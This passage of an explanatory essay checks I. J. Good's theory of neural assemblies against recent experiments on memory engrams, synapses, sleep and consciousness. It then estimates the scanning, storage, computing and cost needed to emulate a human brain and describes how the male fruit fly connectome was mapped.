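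*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* describes the experiment. The mice first got used to box A while on the drug. Mice freeze when they are afraid, and these mice barely froze there, whether the light was on or off. The experimenters then withdrew the drug and gave the mice foot shocks in a different box, B. This tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories of events. A day later, back in box A, the mice froze when the light came on. They had never been shocked there, so the light had apparently revived the fear they learned in box B. One control group went through the procedure without shocks, and the light did not make them freeze. These mice should have had plenty of tagged neurons too, because a new box sets off as much activity in the dentate gyrus without shocks as with them.

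Tagged neurons seem to contribute to ordinary recall, not only to responses forced by light. When Denny and colleagues used light to silence these neurons during ordinary recall, the mice showed less fear, according to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* cites similar evidence from the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Reijmers and colleagues found that ordinary recall reactivates neurons that were active in training, and that mice with more reactivated neurons show more fear.

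Choosing neurons by withdrawing a drug is slow. In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, the mice went without the drug for 24 hours before training, long enough for about 170,000 of Good's half-second assemblies. In 2026, *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* reported an experiment that instead tagged neurons at particular moments of the training. Light made the mice freeze if the tagged neurons had been active during the shocks or while the mice were freezing, but not if they had been active before the shocks or while the mice were not freezing. The groups had similar proportions of tagged neurons, so the number of neurons does not explain the difference.

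Good took from Lashley the view that each memory is spread widely through the brain. The brain-wide mapping partly supports this view, since the researchers found neurons for the same fear memory in several regions. Lashley also claimed that each neuron serves many memories, but a map of regions cannot show whether this is true.

Good found recall more remarkable than retention, and some mouse results suggest he was right to separate them. The 2026 review lists an experiment in which light on the dentate gyrus brought back memories that adult mice had formed in infancy and then forgotten. In *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells*, published in August 2026, three days of extinction training greatly reduced the animals' fear, but light on tagged amygdala neurons restored it. In both cases the brain had kept the memory, but ordinary cues no longer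 triggered it. The slow weakening of unused synapses, which was Good's explanation for forgetting, therefore cannot be the whole cause.

His prediction that memories lose detail over time also holds in mice, but partly for a reason he did not consider. The same review cites Ko and colleagues, who found that the growth of new neurons rearranges the circuits of the hippocampus and turns a precise memory into a general one. When they prevented this growth, the memory stayed precise.

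Together these experiments are strong evidence that particular groups of neurons cause recall. They do not establish that the neurons form an assembly in Hebb's sense, whose members keep one another active, because most of the experiments used light to excite the neurons from outside.

### Completing a pattern

Better evidence that neurons in a group excite one another comes from the visual cortex, where experimenters can activate a few neurons and watch the rest. Neuroscientists call a group of neurons that are consistently active together an ensemble. *Identifying properties of pattern completion neurons in a computational model* describes pattern completion, in which stimulating a few neurons activates an ensemble of tens. This resembles Good's claim that a well-established assembly can be set off by a small fraction of its subassemblies.

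*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) concerns illusory contours, the edges that people see between separate shapes where no line is drawn. In 24 sessions with four mice, the experimenters recorded how several thousand neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to such images. They identified the neurons that respond to the illusory edge and those that respond to the real segments around it, then used light to activate chosen groups in the same session. Activating the neurons for the illusory edge drove pattern completion in the surrounding cortex. Earlier studies had found that the response to illusory edges depends on signals from higher areas, so the local circuit seems to strengthen an inference that also requires those areas.

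*Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (August 2026) describes a decoder, a program that reads neural activity, which was trained to tell which of four orientations of stripes a mouse was looking at. The decoder could then classify the activity produced when the experimenters showed no image and instead used light to activate neurons that share a preferred orientation. In mice, these neurons are scattered among others with different preferences. Good's assemblies could also have members all over the cortex, with unrelated neurons in between.

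Inhibition in the visual cortex seems more selective than Good or Milner supposed. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025), activating an ensemble of neurons shifted the other neurons' activity towards or away from the feature the ensemble represents, depending on the ensemble's size.

All these ensembles are much smaller than Good's assembly for a single word, which had about 170 million neurons. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* reports that activating about a dozen neurons in the cortex can be enough for a mouse to detect the stimulation.

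### How many neurons does a concept use?

Good's estimate of five billion neurons in the cortex was too low. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved tissue from four human brains, counted the cell nuclei, and found about 86 billion neurons in the whole brain, including about 16 billion in the cortex. Counts still vary with the method and the person. *On human nanoscale synaptome* gives published figures for the whole brain from 30 billion to 138 billion, with 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron, and *Cellular computation and cognition* uses a round ten billion for the cortex. Good's figure of "thousands of synapses" per neuron was about right, but an estimate of 300,000 that he had heard at a conference was far too high.

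The larger count does little to weaken Good's theory. An assembly containing a thirtieth of the 16 billion neurons would have about 530 million. Six unrelated assemblies would share about 22 neurons on average instead of seven, and seven assemblies would still share fewer than one, so his limit on interactions between words hardly changes.

The fraction itself is more doubtful. Surgeons implant electrodes in some people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and researchers can record from single neurons while these patients look at pictures. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005 that some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, respond to many different pictures of one person and to few or none of the other pictures. One responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. If only one neuron in the patient's brain did so, the researchers would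 have had almost no chance of finding it with a few electrodes, so there must be many. Stephen Waydo and colleagues used probability calculations in 2006 to estimate that well under one per cent of neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to a given concept.

If the true figure were 1 in 200 throughout the cortex, a word would occupy 80 million neurons. Four unrelated assemblies would share about ten neurons and five would probably share none, so the brain could handle fewer high-order interactions than Good thought. But the lower figure would also help his theory, because two unrelated neurons would belong to the same assembly only once in 40,000 assemblies, or about every five and a half hours, instead of every seven or eight minutes. Their synapse would be much less likely to grow to its maximum strength by accident, a danger Good tried to avoid by making synapses change so rarely.

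The assumption that the whole cortex is as sparse as the medial temporal lobe could easily be wrong. *Hippocampal Discoveries* uses a figure of about 1 in 10 for one part of the rat hippocampus, which is denser than Good's 1 in 30, but this is a value in a model, not a count of cells in people.

Good's analogy with punched cards, which assumes that the best code has half the positions in use, cannot settle the matter either. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, points out that the settings that let a network retrieve the most patterns do not necessarily store the most information per synapse, so there may be no single best fraction for evolution to select.

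### Are synaptic strengths discrete?

Good gave each synapse only a few possible strengths because this made it easier to understand how a memory can last for years. In *All-or-none potentiation at CA3-CA1 synapses* (1998), Petersen, Malenka and colleagues found that what were probably single synapses in the hippocampus strengthened in one jump, and that some needed more stimulation than others.

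O'Connor, Wittenberg and Wang (2005), in *Graded bidirectional synaptic plasticity is composed of switch-like unitary events*, looked for weakening as well. They used slices of hippocampus from young rats and adjusted the stimulating current until it seemed to activate only one synapse. In 37 recordings, they stimulated the synapse once a second. To strengthen it, they raised the voltage of the receiving neuron sharply at every tenth pulse, 40 times in all. To weaken it, they used a smaller rise at every third pulse, 130 times. They observed 21 increases and 12 decreases, all of which looked like sudden steps. On average, an increase more than doubled the strength of the synapse and a decrease roughly halved it. About three quarters of the synapses started out weak and the rest strong.

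These synapses are even more discrete than Good's, with two levels of strength instead of a few. It is less clear whether they change by chance, as his do. The strengthening procedure failed in 8 of the 17 recordings when it came first, but some of those synapses may already have been strong. When it followed an attempt to weaken the synapse, it worked all 12 times. If each of the procedure's 40 pairings had a 1 in 100 chance of strengthening a weak synapse, the procedure would work only about a third of the time. With a 1 in 10 chance, it would work more than 98 per cent of the time. Good's random steps therefore fit this result only if each step is fairly likely, at least with stimulation this strong.

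O'Connor and colleagues followed the changes for 21 minutes at most, so they could not show that a synapse keeps its level for years. *STDP in a Bistable Synapse Model Based on CaMKII* cites a model by Miller and colleagues that suggests how it might. In this model, an enzyme at the synapse has two stable states, and the more active one can last for years even though the cell keeps replacing the molecules. In another model the paper cites, that state lasts only tens of hours.

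The evidence from synapse size is less clear. Larger synapses are generally stronger, so Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used size to estimate strength. In tissue from three rats, they looked for axons that form two synapses with the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair connect the same two neurons and have received the same signals, so their strengths should match if experience determines them. The 17 pairs in the main analysis matched closely in size. The standard deviation within a typical pair was 8.3 per cent of its mean, compared with 39 per cent for synapses that shared an axon but were on different dendrites.

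The largest synapses were 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many different sizes would fit into this range if an observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time:

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.

The factor 1.015 is used because 69 per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean. Twenty-six sizes correspond to 4.7 bits of information, since 2^4.7 is about 26. But 26 is the number of strengths that could be distinguished. Nobody saw a synapse move between 26 fixed levels, and a continuous range of sizes would fit the measurements equally well. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) uses another method and estimates 4 to 10 distinguishable states, which is closer to what Good had in mind.

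The matching pairs fit poorly with Good's learning rule. If five levels divided the range into equal ratios, each level would be nearly three times the size of the one below. Two synapses that changed independently, through rare random steps, would often end up on different levels despite their shared history. Bartol and colleagues explain the match as the result of each synapse averaging its input over time. A synapse that releases its chemical signal in response to half of incoming spikes needs to average over about 145 spikes, which takes about two and a half minutes at one spike a second. One that responds to only a tenth of them needs about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes. This averaging would cancel out most of the randomness before it affected the synapse's strength.

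*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) offers a possible compromise, based on one type of neuron in the mouse visual cortex. It models the size of a synapse as the sum of a two-valued part and a continuous part. When the same two neurons share two synapses, the two-valued parts tend to agree but the continuous parts do not. Experience may therefore set the two-valued part, while random fluctuations dominate the continuous part. If so, Good was right that synapse strengths are partly discrete and that chance affects them, but wrong that the discrete steps are the random part.

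### Holding a thought for ten seconds

To explain short-term memory, Good preferred active subassemblies to Milner's primed neurons. Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander found in 1971 that some neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex keep firing while the animal waits to use information it has just seen. Jan Kamiński and colleagues reported similar neurons in people in 2017. These findings support Good's preference for continuing activity, though nobody has shown that this activity occurs in densely connected clumps that outlast a larger assembly.

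In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that the brain can also hold a memory without continuous firing. A synapse that has just been active briefly keeps some extra calcium and passes on the next signal more strongly, so an occasional burst of activity would be enough to refresh the memory. This is similar to priming, but it happens at the synapse rather than across the whole neuron. In 2017, Michael Wolff and colleagues showed people an irrelevant image while they were holding another one in mind. The brain's electrical response to the irrelevant image revealed what they were remembering, even when activity beforehand gave no sign of it. But electrodes on the scalp can miss weak or scattered activity, so neurons may still have been firing to hold the memory. The brain may well use both continuous firing and temporary changes in synapses.

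Good's theory also no longer needs priming to last for up to a day. The synapses O'Connor studied changed within about a minute, so synapses could hold a memory almost from the start.

### Sleep

Good's suggestion that the sleeping brain replays the day has held up well. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. In 1994 they reported that neurons which had fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Much of this replay happens during ripples, short bursts of fast electrical waves. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues (2009) used electrical pulses to interrupt the ripples while rats rested after training in a maze. These rats learned the maze less well than rats that received the pulses outside the ripples, so the pulses alone do not explain the worse learning.

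Hongyu Chang and colleagues (2025) found that the timing within sleep matters too. A sleeping mouse's pupils grow and shrink, and its brain replays recent experiences mostly when the pupils are small. Interrupting ripples at those times impaired recall of recent memories, but interrupting them when the pupils were large did not.

Good also suggested that the sleeping brain searches for clumps of related ideas and improves its judgements of probability. Replay alone does not establish either claim. *Dynamic and selective engrams emerge with memory consolidation* (2024) does show that memory changes in the hours after training. Five hours after receiving shocks, mice were still unusually fearful in a neutral box, but after twelve hours their fear had become selective. The experiments did not separate the effect of sleep from that of time.

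### One assembly at a time

Good's idea that one assembly dominates the cortex resembles global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In that theory, many unconscious processes compete, and a thought becomes conscious when its content reaches systems throughout the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and others developed a version in which this broadcast begins with a sudden surge of activity, called ignition, that involves the prefrontal cortex. Good also expected an assembly to take over suddenly, but his assemblies could have almost any shape, so his theory did not require the prefrontal cortex to take part.

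In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory. Supporters of both had agreed on the predictions beforehand. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at images, such as faces and objects, for between half a second and a second and a half. Workspace theory predicted another ignition in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappeared, but the researchers generally did not find one. The prefrontal cortex carried information about some aspects of what people saw but not others. The results also did not support one of integrated information theory's main predictions, that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible.

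Some visual areas stayed active for as long as the image was shown, up to a second and a half, whereas in Good's theory an assembly tires after about half a second. This result does not refute him, because he could have replied that the image kept re-exciting the same assembly. The experiment did not test whether a single assembly suppresses all its rivals, and that part of his theory remains open.

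Present evidence supports only part of Penfield's idea of a central control region. The brainstem and thalamus, which lie beneath the cortex, help to keep it awake, and damage to them can cause a coma. But most of the inhibition in the cortex comes from its own inhibitory neurons, so Good did not need a central region to supply it. Cortical neurons also commonly have hundreds of inhibitory synapses, far more than the 39 he allowed in his illustrative calculation. His explanation of sleep waves also fits the evidence poorly. In the 1990s, Mircea Steriade's group showed in cats that the cortex can produce slow waves without the thalamus.

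### Verdicts

A mechanism found in the brain may be of no use to a machine. Testing whether a machine needs assemblies would require building it with and without them and comparing the results, which none of these experiments did. Some of the mechanisms may solve problems that only brains have. For example, discrete synaptic strengths could protect memories from the constant replacement of proteins, but a computer can store a number without proteins. Pattern completion is more likely to be useful to a machine, because any machine that recalls things from partial clues has to do something equivalent, though it might not need neurons.

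The verdicts below therefore apply only to brains.

| Good's claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Reactivating the neurons from an experience can cause recall | Supported in mice |
| Part of an assembly can set off the rest | Supported in the mouse visual cortex, for much smaller groups |
| The human cortex has about five billion neurons | Refuted; it has about 16 billion |
| A word occupies about a thirtieth of the cortex | Untested for the whole cortex; probably far too high for the medial temporal lobe |
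| Synapses have a few discrete strengths | Partly supported |
| Each use has a small chance of changing a synapse's strength | Untested in living animals; the matching pairs count against it |
| Continuing activity holds a thought for several seconds | Supported, though silent storage may also play a part |
| This activity takes place in subassemblies | Untested |
| Primed neurons hold memories for up to a day | Untested |
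| Sleep replays and consolidates experience | Supported in rats and mice |
| Sleep finds clumps of related ideas | Untested |
| One assembly dominates the cortex at a time | Untested in Good's form |
| A central region controls wakefulness | Partly supported; several regions share the work |
| That region supplies the inhibition that limits assemblies | Refuted as the main source of inhibition |
| That region is needed to produce the slow waves of sleep | Refuted |
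| Good's formulas describe association and meaning in the brain | Untested |

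## What would copying a human brain require?

Nobody knows yet whether the brain uses Good's subassemblies. Someone who copied a brain accurately enough would not need to know, because the copy would have them if the original did. In 1958, Good mentioned the possibility of copying a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom turned it into a research plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists and computing experts.

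In their view, copying a brain requires a complete database of its parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. They admit that builders would also need some understanding of the whole brain, to know which data to collect and to tell whether the copy works.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a simulation, which may match only the brain's behaviour, and an emulation, which produces that behaviour through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or notice that it had no memory of it.

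### From tissue to a working model

The most developed way of mapping a brain destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, stain it, and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An electron microscope images every slice. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and most people at the Oxford workshop thought the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Laboratories already image small pieces of tissue this way. Technicians would have to cut a whole human brain into many blocks and match up every axon across the cuts.

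Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, in which their software found some 16,000 neurons. Experts needed more than three and a half hours per neuron to fix the remaining errors. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million person-years. Newer software makes far fewer errors. Another approach gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, so software can recognise two fragments of the same cell even across a gap. But viruses have to carry the genes for these proteins into living neurons, and an injection into the blood currently reaches 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells at best.

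The next step, and perhaps the hardest, is to work out how each cell and synapse behaves. The images show the size of each synapse, which gives some idea of its strength. They show little about which chemicals a neuron releases, which receptors pick them up, or which ion channels (pores that let charged particles through the membrane) it has. Expansion microscopy can supply some of this missing information. It swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and researchers can label about 20 proteins in the same sample.

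Researchers could also record the brain's activity before death and adjust the model until it behaves the same way. But nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In mice, the most recorded at once is about a million neurons near the surface of the cortex, because brain tissue scatters light and hides the deeper cells. In people, a single probe inserted during surgery has picked up about a hundred neurons. Even good recordings may not be enough to identify the right model, since different combinations of cell and synapse properties can produce the same activity.

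Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how structure determines function in worms, flies and young fish, where they can measure both, and then apply the results to mammals. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that rules learned in small brains will carry over to large ones, perhaps with some adjustment. Studying a mouse would test that assumption much better than studying another insect.

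Once the model runs, it needs a body and surroundings, because a brain that gets no input and can't act on anything will not behave normally. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating all of a person's muscles would take about 10^14 operations per second, and that a world convincing to all the senses would take several times as many. Both are small compared with the computation needed to simulate the brain. A video game engine might be good enough for early tests, though an emulated person might find such a world confining. Sandberg and Bostrom also think a new emulation might need time to learn to use its unfamiliar body.

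### How much data would a scan produce?

Shapson-Coe's sample had a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, or 1.4 million gigabytes. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same rate it would produce

1.4 / 1.05 × 1,200,000 = 1.6 million petabytes, or 1.6 zettabytes.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an image of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, assuming that each point in the image is a cube 10 nanometres wide and is stored in two bytes. They cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025, so the image would fill at least an eighth of it. With cubes 25 nanometres wide, the total drops to 0.13 to 0.18 zettabytes, but thin axons would be harder to follow.

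One compression method has made electron microscope images 128 times smaller without making the neurons harder to trace. At that rate, the scan would shrink to about 20,000 petabytes. Scanning a brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits of data per second before compression, far less than the 13,000 that Google has reported a network inside its data centres can carry.

The finished model would be much smaller than the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes for each of 10^15 connections, which comes to 8 petabytes, or about 1/250,000 of a two-zettabyte scan. Researchers could in principle delete the images once they had extracted the wiring, but they would probably want to keep them for the first few brains, in case they had left out something important.

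Taking the images is a bigger obstacle than storing them. The fastest electron microscopes use 91 beams at once and, allowing for interruptions, can image up to about 200 million points per second. Twenty of them would need four years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. This may be optimistic, since Zanichelli and colleagues elsewhere estimate that the job would take 40 to 50 microscopes five years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging it in four years would take 48,000 microscopes.

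### How fast would the computer have to be?

A simple way to estimate the computing power needed is to count the signals that pass through synapses each second. The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. In patients, neurons in the cortex and hippocampus typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest. Multiplying these ranges gives between 5 × 10^13 and 4 × 10^15 signals per second. If the computer needs ten operations to handle each signal, it must perform between 5 × 10^14 and 4 × 10^16 operations per second. During a demanding task, some cortical neurons fire 20 times a second. If every neuron in the brain did, the upper figure would rise to 2 × 10^17.

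Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 300,000 and 4 million operations per second. Simulating the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would therefore take between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second, provided that a human neuron requires no more computation than a mouse neuron.

Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a model of this kind is higher, at 10^18, mainly because their computer updates every connection a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived. Their figure is also imprecise, since the factors they list (10^15 connections, ten operations per update and a thousand updates a second) multiply to 10^19.

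Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 from similar reasoning about neurons and synapses. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. But Carlsmith was estimating how much computing power a machine needs to do what the brain does, given the right software, and such a machine could use shortcuts that the brain doesn't. An emulation has to reproduce how the brain works, so it could easily need more.

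El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has reached about 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second in a standard test. This exceeds all of these estimates except the uncorrected product of Sandberg and Bostrom's factors. If copying a brain only requires tracking the spikes and the state of each synapse, computers are already fast enough.

Memory is a tighter constraint. A single top-end graphics processor can perform the roughly 10^14 operations per second that a model of a mouse brain needs, but the model needs one or two terabytes of memory, several times what one such processor has. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a model of a human brain would need between 1.3 and 2.6 petabytes. El Capitan has between five and six petabytes, which would cover this but not the 8 petabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom allow. The processors must also exchange signals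 constantly, because neurons connect to others all over the brain, so slow data transfer would limit the simulation even if the processors were fast.

### What if the chemistry inside cells matters?

All these estimates leave out most of what goes on inside a neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which someone might try to emulate a brain, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. The table gives their figures for six of these levels. Its last column divides the operations for each level by El Capitan's speed, ignoring the computer's memory limits.

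| What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Time for El Capitan to compute one second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| Spikes and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 | About half a second |
| Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | An hour and a half |
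| Also concentrations of small molecules | A million | 10^25 | 64 days |
| Also proteins and gene activity | 10 million | 10^26 | Almost two years |
| Every molecule separately | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | Over 10^17 years |

Simulating the brain's small molecules rather than just its spikes takes ten million times as much computing. It also requires a harder scan, because electron microscopes cannot measure the concentrations of most of these molecules, and a faster computer would not provide the missing data.

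Whether anyone needs to go that far depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A program that emulates an old computer copies its ones and zeros but ignores the currents in its chips, because small changes in a current don't turn a one into a zero. In turbulent water, however, small eddies affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the small eddies will go wrong. If the brain has a manageable level of detail that small changes at lower levels don't disturb, a model can ignore everything below it. Otherwise, emulation is not feasible.

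If a synapse really has only two stable strengths, as experiments on single synapses by O'Connor and colleagues suggest, a model could record which one it has and leave out the enzymes that maintain it. The model would still need the right rule for when the strength changes, and that rule might depend on some of the chemistry. However, stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision, so small disturbances do not always fade away. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that an emulation only has to behave as the original brain might have behaved, given the random noise in all brains, and need not predict exactly what that brain would have done.

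When they polled the workshop, most participants thought the right level of detail lay somewhere between spikes and small molecules. Across that range, their own estimates of the computing needed differ by a factor of ten million. Two participants thought a coarser model might do. Another two thought the first emulations might have to include the states of protein complexes or their locations in the cell, although later ones could be simpler. This was an informal poll of people interested in emulation, so it isn't strong evidence.

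Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered the question open. They list several things that might matter, including glial cells (brain cells other than neurons), hormones, and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once. Researchers could settle some of this by building models of the same small brain at different levels of detail and comparing them with the real animal.

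### Good's price

Good estimated that simulating a brain would cost about ten dollars per neuron, or a hundred billion dollars in all. The total implies ten billion neurons, twice the number he gave for the cortex. At the same price per neuron, the modern estimate of 86 billion neurons would bring the cost to $860 billion. US consumer prices have risen a little more than tenfold since 1963, so $860 billion then is about $9 trillion in today's money, or roughly $105 per neuron.

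If modelling a brain's spikes is enough to copy it, Good's price was far too high. The supercomputer El Capitan cost about $600 million, which is less than a cent for each neuron in a human brain. If the model also has to track currents and ion channels, running it in real time would take about 5,600 such machines and cost more than $3 trillion, or about $39 per neuron. In that case Good's figure looks quite reasonable, although he had little way of knowing that.

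Good's price doesn't include the cost of mapping the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent maps of young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, which happens to be almost exactly Good's ten dollars after inflation. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The real cost with the same methods would probably be higher, because many mammalian neurons are larger and have more complex branches than those of a young fish.

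Estimating from the price of microscope time gives a similar total for a human brain. An hour on an advanced electron microscope costs between $1,000 and $5,000. Imaging a mouse brain would take about 700,000 hours, or $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion, and imaging a human brain about 1.7 billion hours, or $1.7 trillion to $8.3 trillion. These figures cover only the imaging. An order for 48,000 microscopes would presumably bring a discount, but not one large enough to change the conclusion.

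Future methods could be much cheaper, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect a mouse programme to cost between $100 million and the low billions. But mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require the price to fall to about a cent per neuron. The price fell by a factor of 165 between the worm and the fish, and it would have to fall by another factor of 8,600 to reach a cent.

### A human brain or a particular person's brain?

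Sandberg and Bostrom set different standards for a generic human emulation and a copy of one individual. A generic emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and be able to learn whatever people can. An individual emulation would also keep most of the original person's memories and skills, and resemble that person more than anyone else. They left aside whether it would be conscious or would be the same person.

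A generic emulation is easier to build than a copy of a particular person because its builders could combine data from many brains and fill the gaps with averages. If Good and Hebb were right, a person's memories depend on the strengths of that person's own synapses, so averages could not replace them. Good wanted an intelligent machine and did not care whose brain it resembled, so a generic emulation would have been enough for him, though it would still have to be taught.

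A 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, led by Ruohan Zhang, discusses "digital twins" of the brain, which are models of one living person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. According to the University of Warwick's summary, *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Zhang and her colleagues argue that a twin's accuracy depends less on how many neurons a computer can simulate than on how much of the real brain anyone can measure. Their "measurement-defined emulation scale" is therefore based on the resolution and completeness of the data, and on whether researchers can update them, rather than on the number of neurons.

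Since nobody can map every synapse in a living person, researchers propose combining detailed electron microscope maps of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI scans of the person's whole brain. They have used MRI to build models with 86 billion simulated neurons. According to a review covered in The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, present systems are only partial counterparts of real brains.

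This is because the scans are too coarse. One of these models used MRI data in cubes three millimetres wide. At the density Shapson-Coe's team found, a cube of cortex that size would contain more than 400,000 neurons and about four billion synapses. The scan cannot show how any two of those neurons connect, so the builders have to use rules to fill in the wiring. Such a model might be useful for studying epilepsy or the effects of a drug, but it would not contain the person's memories.

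The review is convincing about measurement, but an emulation would not need constant updating. That requirement comes from the review's definition of a twin. If someone gave their brain to be scanned after death, the copy would only need to match the brain as it was then. Electron microscopes can already capture the necessary detail in dead tissue, a cubic millimetre at a time. However, a dead brain has no activity to compare with the model, and recordings made during life would cover a tiny fraction of its neurons.

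Behaviour would be easier to check. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal such as a snail or an insect, scanning its brain, and then testing whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to.

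## Which brains have been mapped, and what do the maps leave out?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. The largest finished connectome is of a male fruit fly. A team led by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia made it with Google and several universities (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*).

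### How to map a fly

The team dissected hundreds of five-day-old flies, removing the brain together with the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. They examined 44 samples with X-rays, chose the best one and cut it with a hot knife into 66 slabs, each about 20 micrometres thick. A beam of ions then shaved each slab 8 nanometres at a time while an electron microscope photographed the exposed surface. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image 0.054 cubic millimetres of tissue, which would fit into a cube less than 0.4 millimetres across.

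Software joined the slabs and traced the neurons. The tracing program was a flood-filling network, an artificial neural net that starts at one point inside a neuron and spreads through the image until it reaches the cell's membrane. It can mistakenly break one neuron into fragments or join two into one. Gerald Rubin, a senior author, explained in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that wrong joins are harder to fix than breaks, so the proofreaders asked Google for versions that were "less greedy". Twenty-nine expert proofreaders corrected the tracing over three years, which took about 44 person-years of work, or roughly half an hour per neuron.

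Other programs looked for synapses. They found 46 million sending sites and 312 million contacts, since one sending site in a fly usually contacts several receiving sites. In samples that people had labelled, about 18 per cent of the contacts the programs reported were false, and they missed about 19 per cent of the real ones.

The team then sorted the neurons into 11,691 types by their shapes and connections, and 97.5 per cent of them matched a type in an earlier fly map. To label the transmitters, the chemicals that neurons release at synapses, the team trained an image classifier on cells whose transmitter was known from other experiments. The classifier predicts a transmitter from a small region around each sending site, and each neuron gets the most common prediction among its sites. The team had few known cells for checking serotonin and octopamine, so its recommended labels mark neurons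 with those predictions as "unclear".

Reports of the results differ on the number of neurons and connections. International Business Times gave the fly about 150,000 neurons and more than 300 million connections. Berg and colleagues counted 166,691 neurons, and *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work, gives 166,700 for the version published in *Cell* in September 2026. Google's own account, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), puts the connections at 125 million.

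The counts of 312 million and 125 million connections come from the same data. The larger includes every contact the software detected, while the smaller includes only the 40.1 per cent with an identified neuron at both ends. Most of the rest lead to thin twigs that nobody has traced back to a neuron. The figure of 150,000 neurons is harder to explain. It is higher than the 141,780 neuron nuclei the team found, partly because it includes sensory fibres whose cell bodies lie outside the brain and nerve cord.

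A map that misses 60 per cent of the contacts should still show nearly all the strong connections, although it will miss many weak ones. If each contact independently has a 40 per cent chance of being mapped, two neurons with 20 contacts between them have only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of appearing unconnected, while two neurons with two contacts have a 36 per cent chance. Real losses are less independent than this, since one lost twig can carry several contacts, but the conclusion should still hold.

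### The maps so far

Researchers finished the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, by hand. Rubin was a student at the laboratory in Cambridge when the project began in the early 1970s. He recalled that the team bought a large computer to do the tracing, took about two years to realise it was far too weak, and went back to photographic prints and coloured pens. The team published the map in 1986.

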